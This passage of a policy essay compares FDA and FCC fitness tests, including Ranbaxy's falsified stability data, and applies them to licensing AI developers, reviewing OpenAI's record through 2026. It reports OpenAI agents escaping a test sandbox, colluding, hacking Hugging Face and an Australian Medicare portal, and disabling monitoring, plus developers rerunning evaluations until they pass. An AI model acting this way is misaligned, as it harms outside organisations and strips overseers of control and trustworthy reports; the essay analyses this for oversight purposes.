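- commit in writing to a corrective action operating plan, with controls that would prevent a repetition.

FDA inspectors then return to look for positive evidence that the data are reliable, rather than accepting the consultants' findings without further investigation. One commenter on the draft policy had warned about a case in which a consultant missed the fraud.

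The FDA explained its choices when it published the final version. In the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), it declined to require proof of intent. Data can be unreliable because of carelessness, and a pattern of material errors may be reason enough to stop a review. The agency also saw no need for a hearing first, since pausing a review is not a final decision on the application. One commenter wanted it to bar companies that had shown "a fundamental lack of character and integrity". The FDA replied that it had no express power to do so. (Congress gave it a power to bar companies and individuals in 1992.)

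Companies also asked the FDA to limit its checks to applications directly connected to the misconduct. The agency refused to make this a rule, because every company that had bribed FDA employees also turned out to have submitted fraudulent data. When it found fraud in one application, it usually found more in others. It would still keep the check narrow if one person was responsible and could have affected only a few applications. It could also continue reviewing an important new treatment, such as a drug for AIDS, while it checked the data.

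Another commenter noted that a company that discovered its own fraud, and thought the FDA unlikely to find it, had no incentive to report it. The FDA agreed that this mattered but left it for a wider policy on penalties. It did concede that a company does not trigger an assessment merely by submitting bad data, if it does so because the law requires full disclosure and clearly labels the data as fraudulent.

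### Ranbaxy and the refrigerated samples

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drug manufacturer and sold generic drugs in the United States. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a warning letter about Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in June 2006 and two more in September 2008 covering other sites. That same month, the FDA blocked imports of 30 of the company's drugs because of manufacturing violations.

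On 25 February 2009 the FDA invoked the Application Integrity Policy against Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant. Its letter to the company's chief executive, Malvinder Singh, stated that Ranbaxy had submitted untrue statements of material fact, including the results of stability tests, in which a laboratory stores samples at a set temperature and analyzes them at intervals to find out how long a drug lasts. Ranbaxy had reported testing samples at room temperature when it had kept them in a refrigerator, an FDA official said in *Ranbaxy falsified drug data* (Ghose). Many drugs break down more slowly in the cold, so this could make a shelf life look longer than it was. The Pink Sheet's *Time Waits for No Lab, Ranbaxy Learns* reported that the laboratory was overworked and had also backdated its tests, and that samples supposedly tested at 30, 60 and 90 days had all been tested on the same day. *FDA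 Halts Review of Drugs from Ranbaxy Plant* (Perrone, 2009) reported that the false results concerned more than two dozen drugs.

The FDA applied the policy only to data from Paonta Sahib. According to its letter, quoted in *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility* (Karst, 2009), it stopped reviewing every application that contained such data. These included applications for some drugs that Ranbaxy made in the United States but had tested in India. The agency did not tell patients to stop taking the company's products. It had no evidence that drugs already on sale failed their quality specifications and had identified no health risk from them (FDA, 2009). It stopped the reviews because it could not rely on the evidence of quality, without having to show that any drug was bad.

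A company with several factories can stay in business under such a restriction. In November 2011, while the policy was in force at Paonta Sahib, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which the company made in New Jersey. In January 2012 the Justice Department filed a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, covering the company's manufacturing.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary, pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three for selling adulterated drugs and four for knowingly making false statements to the FDA (The Pharma Letter, *US DoJ says Ranbaxy pleads guilty and agrees to pay $500 million*). The penalties were $150 million in criminal fines and forfeitures and $350 million to settle civil claims (Department of Justice, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). A court unsealed a whistleblower's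 lawsuit against the company the same day (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*, 2013). The FDA had stopped its reviews more than four years before the plea. If it had waited for a conviction, it would have had to keep evaluating drugs from data it already believed to be false.

Ranbaxy answered that the conduct had occurred several years earlier and that its current managers had cooperated fully, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). But in September 2013 the FDA stopped the company's Mohali factory from making drugs for the American market, and in January 2014 it did the same at Toansa. Staff there had retested materials that failed quality tests until they got acceptable results, and had not reported the failures.

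The Indian company Sun Pharma completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in March 2015. The FDA let the Mohali plant resume production in 2017 but sent Sun a letter about non-compliance there in 2023. In the London casino case that Transport for London cited, new owners and managers helped the companies show they were fit again. But a new owner could not make the old data from the Paonta Sahib plant reliable, and the plant was still on the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* on 5 August 2026, more than seventeen years after the FDA put it there.

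### A policy the FDA has stopped using

That list had only eleven firms on it in August 2026, and the FDA believed five of them were out of business. The agency last added a company, Hill Dermaceuticals, in October 2011, and removed it in December 2021. Some companies added earlier came off the list sooner. Plus Orthopedics spent about three and a half years on it, and Diagnostic Products Corporation about eighteen months.

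Fraudulent applications may have become rarer, but the FDA has also handled at least one serious case without the policy. In 2019 it emerged that scientists at AveXis, a Novartis company, had manipulated test data in an application for a new gene therapy. Novartis dismissed the scientists linked to the manipulation. The FDA said that only a small part of the data appeared to be affected and that it would assess all the information before deciding whether to take further action, according to BioPharm International's *Data Integrity Violations Draw Strong FDA Rebukes*. The agency never added AveXis to the list. Apparently little enough data was affected for the FDA to assess it separately, and the 1991 policy already gave officials discretion when a therapy was new and important, as this one was. But the FDA has not invoked the policy against anyone new for almost fifteen years, so the policy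 is unlikely to deter many applicants.

### Bad character or bad data

The FCC and the FDA would often object to the same company, but they would disagree about an applicant that concealed a fact that would not have changed the decision. An official following *WOKO* would still treat the willingness to deceive as serious. An official following the FDA's policy would ask whether the lie makes anything in the application less reliable, and might find that it does not.

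The two approaches disagree in the opposite direction when a laboratory is honest but careless. If it mixes up samples, its data are useless, and the FDA can stop its review for that reason alone, while an agency looking for dishonesty would have no grounds to act.

The remedies differ too. Replacing dishonest managers largely answers an objection to a company's character, but someone still has to redo the tests behind the results they submitted. If an independent laboratory repeats all the tests and confirms the results, the agency can rely on the data even if the people who falsified the originals are still in charge.

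Neither agency kept strictly to one argument. The D.C. Circuit emphasized that the FCC had more than 10,000 stations to license and depended on what they told it, which is an argument about reliable information. The FDA justified its wide checks partly by the kind of company it was dealing with, pointing out that companies that bribed officials also faked data. An agency has to prove less if it relies on the argument about reliable information. It can act on the principle that an applicant must supply adequate evidence, without establishing what anyone intended. The resulting restriction is also narrower, since it extends only as far as the doubtful data.

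### When a developer tests its own model

A frontier developer would probably support its application with its own evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. An agency might use them to decide, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The FDA's argument seems to apply directly, since the developer has an interest in the results and controls how the tests are done.

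A developer can mislead the agency even if every result it reports is true. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of models are dangerous, and that a test passes 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. If a model passes on a single run, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 percent to 5 percent. Now suppose the developer can run the test up to five times, with independent results, and reports only a pass. A dangerous model will pass at least once about 67 percent of the time, and a safe one almost always, so the reported pass leaves a 14 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The developer has repeated the test until the model passed and left out the failures, as Ranbaxy's staff did at Toansa, and RKO also left out facts that mattered.

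But an agency can often repeat a test on a model far more easily than a drug study. Drug stability tests take months or years because the samples have to age. Many model evaluations take days or weeks, if the agency has the model, the computing power and staff who can run them. In the example, if officials ignored the developer's result and ran the test once themselves, a pass would bring the risk back down to 5 percent. They would also need to confirm that the developer had given them the same model it planned to release. For results of this kind, a developer's dishonesty mostly adds to the agency's work, and it is a sufficient reason to refuse a license only if the agency cannot do that work.

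Officials cannot recreate other evidence, such as a year of security logs needed to check whether someone stole a model, or observations of how the model behaved when the developer's staff used it. They may also be unable to tell whether the developer trained the model on the test questions unless they can trust its training records. The FDA's argument applies fully to this kind of evidence. If the developer has falsified such records and no independent copy exists, the licensing agency has no good basis for finding that the license conditions are met, whatever it thinks of the developer's managers.

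One difficulty with copying the FDA's policy is that methods for evaluating AI are much less settled than methods for testing a drug's shelf life, and honest developers will make mistakes. If every material error raised doubts about all of a developer's data, an agency might pause most of its applications. The FDA's requirement of a pattern would help, as would its willingness to accept bad data that the applicant has labeled as bad. A developer that reports a flawed test and explains the flaw gives officials some reason to believe its other results.

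Limiting the scope of a restriction would be harder with an AI developer. The FDA could restrict only the Paonta Sahib factory because Ranbaxy had others. If a single team evaluates all of a developer's models, doubts about that team would affect every application, and restricting its data would amount to restricting the company. The FDA's exception for important treatments suggests a solution. The licensing agency could have an independent team repeat the decisive tests while it investigated the original ones. It could also leave existing models in use, as the FDA left Ranbaxy's drugs on sale, unless it had evidence that the models were dangerous.

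An agency that can stop a review on a reasonable doubt should also have a deadline for resolving it, after which it must either resume the review or refuse the license and let the developer challenge the decision. One commenter on the FDA's draft policy objected that stopping a review amounted to barring the company, which the agency had no legal power to do. The FDA replied that a pause still left approval possible. That is true of a pause lasting a few weeks, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a long pause could have the same effect as a refusal.

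## OpenAI's record from the 2023 board crisis to the 2026 incidents

No agency has had to decide whether OpenAI is fit to build frontier models. As of December 2026, the company's record contains many complaints about its honesty but very little that a court has decided. The record runs from the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 to the hacking incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into other organizations' computers.

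The table marks an item as disputed if both sides have given an account and no neutral body has chosen between them.

| Matter | Status in December 2026 | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's candor with his board | Disputed | An outside review concluded that his conduct did not require his removal |
| Abandoning the nonprofit's mission | Allegation; a court dismissed the claims as too late | A competitor brought the lawsuit to sabotage it |
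| 20 percent of computing power for long-term safety research | Disputed | The promise covered safety work across the company |
| Threatening departing staff with the loss of their shares | Admission; Altman's knowledge is disputed | It never took anyone's shares and has dropped the terms |
| Releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of California's AI safety law | Allegation | The law did not require the missing safeguards for this model |
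| Altman telling senators he had no equity | Disputed | He held none directly |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Admission; recklessness is an allegation | Every major developer faces the problem, and it has strengthened its safeguards |
| The Australian Medicare breach | Admission; the reason for the delay is disputed | It needed time to check the facts |
| Withholding information from California | Allegation in a pending lawsuit | It has cooperated constructively |
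| Dismissing three safety researchers | Disputed | They broke rules on sensitive information |

None of these items is a finding against the company, but several of the admissions are serious.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

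The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, finances or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Altman rejoined the board.

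OpenAI has never published the full report. The summary rules out several explanations for the dismissal but not the one the board gave, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive whether or not he misled them. A licensing agency would want the full report. OpenAI might withhold it as confidential legal advice, but officials could still ask for the underlying documents and interview the former directors.

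One of those directors, Helen Toner, gave examples in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The campaign group Public Citizen relied on similar claims in *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*. Bret Taylor, who had become the board's chair, answered by citing WilmerHale's conclusion that the dismissal was not about safety, but this does not address the claim about ChatGPT.

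### Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity Musk had funded. The case produced the only sworn evidence about the events of 2023.

Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, voted to remove Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." He drew much of it from material provided by Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers asked Altman about Murati's testimony that he told different people contradictory things. Altman replied more than once that he had not seen such testimony from former colleagues, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. When Musk's lawyer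 asked whether business associates had repeatedly called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say so.

This evidence is stronger than an anonymous complaint, because the witnesses worked closely with Altman and risked prosecution if they lied. But Sutskever and Murati both later founded their own AI companies, and their accounts partly overlap. They also describe dealings inside the company, and an executive who tells colleagues different things may still be careful with officials. Even so, a regulator would have good reason to get his assurances in writing.

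On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, leaving an antitrust question for later. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

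The verdict therefore neither clears OpenAI nor counts against it. The time limits that protect defendants from old claims would not bind a licensing agency, which could read the testimony and question the same witnesses further. The agency would have to give OpenAI a chance to answer, which the FCC did not give RKO over its financial reports.

### The change of corporate form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. When it proposed a larger restructuring, critics petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter that it was complying with the law and would continue to do so, and that many of the critics' arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly.

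After investigating for about a year and a half, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had obtained concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritize safety. OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

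The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed that October, resembles a license with conditions. Under it, the nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

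Bonta relied on what OpenAI had told him when he agreed not to object to the restructuring. His consent was conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights, so later evidence that OpenAI had concealed something important would put the approval in doubt. The restructuring is therefore more useful to a licensing agency than the quarrel over whether OpenAI should ever have sought profits, because the agency can compare what OpenAI told an official in writing with what it then did.

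The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had full legal power to do so, but could not make the decision last once employees and investors opposed it. An agency should therefore ask whether the safety committee has ever stopped or delayed a release that managers wanted, and read the minutes. If the committee has never used its power, officials have no evidence that it would work under pressure.

### Promises about computing power and former employees

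In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with it, that the company had never provided the promised share.

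After five senators asked whether OpenAI would keep the promise, the company told them it had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources over several years and had always meant this to cover safety work across the company. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which tied the computing power to superalignment.

The two versions also differ in size. If, for example, OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after July 2023, the original amount would equal only 2 percent of the new total, and the version given to senators would be ten times larger. But "safety" can include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which the company would have to do anyway to sell the product. Computing use leaves records, so OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much went to long-term research each quarter, but it has not done so.

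The terms for departing employees are better documented. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked people leaving the company to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth. Altman admitted that the documents contained such a provision and wrote that he was embarrassed by it. He said that he had not known about it and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that had his signature and gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. Executives often sign documents they haven't read closely, so the signature does not prove that he lied. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

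OpenAI corrected this failure quickly once it became public. But the terms are closely relevant to licensing, because former employees are among the few people who can tell an agency that a developer's account is false. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from approaching regulators. OpenAI responded that its policies protected their right to do so.

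A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that some of them had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with that person. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers said nobody had explained in writing what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand.

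Both accounts could be partly true. Companies are entitled to protect trade secrets, and disappearing messages make it harder to establish what the researchers shared. A licensing agency could avoid much of the problem by letting employees report safety concerns confidentially to its officials, so that employees would not have to choose between staying silent and leaking.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed safety framework

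OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for each danger. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that the framework required for such a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the alleged omission could be illegal.

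OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework required the additional safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

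OpenAI's reading may be right. The bigger problem is that OpenAI waited until it released the model to explain that reading, though it could have amended the framework beforehand. When a company interprets an unclear promise in its own favor at the last moment, an agency has less reason to rely on its next promise, even if the interpretation is defensible. An agency could require developers to ask about unclear terms before release.

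The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office sued OpenAI in November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex remains an allegation by a private group. The hacking incidents later that year do not prove it, because they involved other models.

### What Altman told the Senate

Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. When a senator asked whether he made a lot of money, he replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company later disclosed on its website that he had an indirect interest through an investment fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. In December 2024 Altman acknowledged that interest, called it tiny, and said he had once held another through a different fund.

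Critics say Altman misled the senators, while his defenders point out that he owned no shares himself. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar defense from RKO, which had argued that its statements were technically correct. However, RKO had a formal duty to volunteer relevant facts, and it omitted an investigation into bribery. Altman was answering an unexpected question about his pay. His answer was incomplete, but it deserves little weight alone because the omitted interest was small and OpenAI disclosed it without an investigation.

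Two years later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. An agency should not hold this change of position against him, because companies must be free to oppose the rules that officials will apply to them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had placed the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

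Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, days after the attack ended, OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were leaving the test environment and misusing other organizations' computers.

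In August OpenAI published a technical report, and two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published reviews. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored.

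Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Yicai's *美国参议院委员会对OpenAI展开调查* (2026) reports that he considered OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity tests reckless and objected that it had removed many important details from its report. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI had some reason to withhold technical details that could help other attackers, but that reason does not apply to giving officials a complete version in confidence.

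OpenAI also paused or delayed some of its work. In August it began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after starting that run, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks.

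These pauses are better evidence of reform than a promise, because they delayed products in a highly competitive market. But the September escape happened after OpenAI had already strengthened its controls, much as Uber's photo fraud followed its new reporting rules. OpenAI also decides alone when a pause ends. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to continue the pause until independent oversight existed and to protect whistleblowers.

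In November OpenAI let four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its internal systems. They can see experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring tools, according to Inc. Russia. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. When METR wanted to publish findings from an earlier pilot, OpenAI removed some of them, METR said. Such access is useful to a licensing agency only if the organizations can tell it what OpenAI did not let them see or publish.

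### The Medicare portal and the delay in reporting it

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier test and training runs and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. The agent was researching medical spending and had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency's site. It then hacked a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program.

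Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, using documents that the government released in November:

- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally.
- On 10 September, at 2.42 in the morning, OpenAI sent an email to an address where the public can report security weaknesses.
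- The following afternoon, government staff noticed the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- Nine days after OpenAI sent the email, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after it knew. It said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. He also ordered an investigation into why the government had not detected the breach itself, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

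The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but he also called the breach utterly unacceptable. A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime.

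For a fitness test, how OpenAI notified Australia matters more than the file names. OpenAI may reasonably have needed some weeks to check one incident among billions of runs, but it could have warned Australia on the first day that it was investigating a possible breach, as hospitals and banks do when they suspect one. An email to a public inbox was a poor way for a company of OpenAI's size to notify the government it had hacked. However, OpenAI found the breach through its own search and reported it, after the government had noticed nothing for almost three months.

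On 16 September OpenAI published new rules for disclosing such incidents and promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain," according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters also reports that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

### California's lawsuit

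Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about a year after agreeing not to oppose its restructuring. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It attributes this to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

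International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI counted these incidents itself and that they were not 80 confirmed attacks. The state wants repayment of profits, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and court orders to change how OpenAI works. The penalties would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size unless a court counted very many violations, but an order controlling how it tests models could affect its whole business.

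OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major developer has identified. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards. OpenAI had described the July attack as a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its test environments better and spend more on detecting misbehavior, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

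The allegation closest to the Binance case concerns OpenAI's response to subpoenas from Bonta's office. OpenAI allegedly answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

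An official should be careful about holding OpenAI's answers to the attorney general against it, because the attorney general was a likely opponent in court. Companies often negotiate over an opponent's demands for information, and a judge can decide what they must hand over. But a license applicant would have the same duty as RKO to volunteer relevant facts, so OpenAI's answers may be lawful now and still be inadequate in an application. If OpenAI gave a licensing agency the same answers about its 80 incidents, the agency would have good grounds to refuse the license.

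Other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on users. Eight states alleged in October that it had coached people to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters. The Florida Attorney General had earlier accused OpenAI and Altman of falsely assuring users that the product was safe. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. If a court found that OpenAI or Altman knew the assurances were false, that would matter to a fitness test. Until then, the allegations add little to the evidence on fitness, though the cases are worth following.

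### Attributing the record to a changed company

Since 2023, most of OpenAI's old board has left, as have Sutskever, Murati and Leike, and the business has taken a new legal form. Altman has led the company throughout, except for five days in November 2023.

OpenAI's new legal form should make almost no difference. The company persuaded Bonta to accept the restructuring partly by promising to keep the same mission, remain under the nonprofit's control, and preserve the safety committee's existing powers. It could not then fairly claim to be a different company when an agency examined its record. California named both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation in its lawsuit.

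Changes in personnel matter more, but how much depends on the item. The agency should ask who made a decision, whether they still have authority, and whether the company has changed the procedure that allowed it. The terms for departing staff therefore deserve little weight now as a policy, since OpenAI has dropped them. The question of what Altman knew still matters because he is still in charge. The promise of computing power is also attributable to the present company, because OpenAI restated it to senators after the team's leaders had left.

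New directors usually help an applicant's case because they replace the people responsible for the misconduct. In 2023, however, the directors who left OpenAI's board were the ones who had accused the chief executive of a lack of candor, and he stayed, so their departure is no evidence that he became more candid. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the old board handled the dismissal badly and that experienced directors now supervise him with better information. The agency could test this by asking the directors, separately and in confidence, whether they learn about incidents in time. Uber's London board, for example, heard about the photo fraud months late.

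Some of the evidence is about Altman personally rather than the company that would hold the license. His conduct is still relevant, because British law treats the honesty of managers as part of a firm's suitability, and a chief executive's statements to officials are the company's statements. But doubts about Altman alone would justify trying a narrower remedy before refusing the license. The agency could require OpenAI to have an independent officer certify each safety report and to give its safety committee its own staff to check the reports.

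### Why the record might count against OpenAI

The case against OpenAI would depend more on what people responsible for oversight say they were not told than on the attack. In 2023 the directors said Altman had not been candid with them. OpenAI made departing employees agree to stay silent or give up their shares. Australia waited a month to hear about a breach OpenAI had already recorded, and California says it still lacks a full account of 80 other breaches. These complaints span three years and come from people with very different interests.

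The 2026 incidents also matter because no agency can watch every training run, so it would need OpenAI to detect dangerous behavior and report it. In July 2026 OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect hundreds of its agents attacking another company for two and a half days. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Under a rule like the British one, the applicant must satisfy the agency, and officials could conclude that OpenAI had failed to do so even if they did not find that anyone had lied.

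### Why it might not

OpenAI's defenders could begin by noting that the company itself counted the 80 incidents, searched its old runs for the Medicare breach and reported that agents could disable its monitoring. It also delayed training and a major release as a precaution. They could argue that denying OpenAI a license on this evidence would teach other developers to stop looking for problems, since a developer that looked less carefully or disclosed less would have a cleaner record.

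The older complaints are weaker than their number suggests. A court dismissed Musk's claims, WilmerHale found no safety concern behind Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI dropped the terms for departing staff before any authority ordered it to. Several witnesses now compete with the company. The attorney general examined OpenAI for a year and a half and then accepted its structure. Lying to a regulator distinguished RKO and Ranbaxy from Uber, and nobody has yet shown that OpenAI did this.

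The complaints are stronger evidence together if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of developers are not candid, and that an overseer has a 30 percent chance of complaining about a developer's honesty if it is candid and a 60 percent chance if it is not. Five independent complaints would raise the probability that a developer is not candid from 10 percent to about 78 percent. If the five people had relied on one another, so that there were really only two independent complaints, the probability would rise to about 31 percent. Satisfied overseers would also lower the estimate. With five independent complaints and three other overseers who were satisfied, the probability would be about 40 percent.

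Sutskever's memo relied on Murati's material, so their complaints should count as one. But the board's complaint in 2023 and Australia's in 2026 were unrelated. An official would also have to ask those who have not complained, such as the government bodies that test OpenAI's models, whether the company has been open with them.

On the present evidence, it would be premature either to refuse OpenAI a license or to grant it an ordinary one. Its strongest admissions show that it could not reliably contain or monitor its own agents, which would justify limiting its most dangerous tests until an outside body had checked the repairs. Whether the doubts about its candor are justified depends on documents OpenAI already has: the WilmerHale report, its records of computing use, and its records of when it discovered and reported each of the 80 incidents. An agency could ask for all of these as soon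 as OpenAI applied for a license.

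## Voluntary commitments and disclosures at Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

An agency judging OpenAI could start from sworn testimony and official complaints, but for Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI it would have to rely mostly on comparing the companies' public promises with what they later published. That comparison works only if a promise was precise enough to tell whether the company kept it.

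### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in 2024, but xAI did not join. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would test their models with outside experts, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety evaluations and main limitations.

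The commitments set no deadlines. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company with the second-best model could release it without a report. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. Some of the wording hardly describes a task, such as the agreement to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children".

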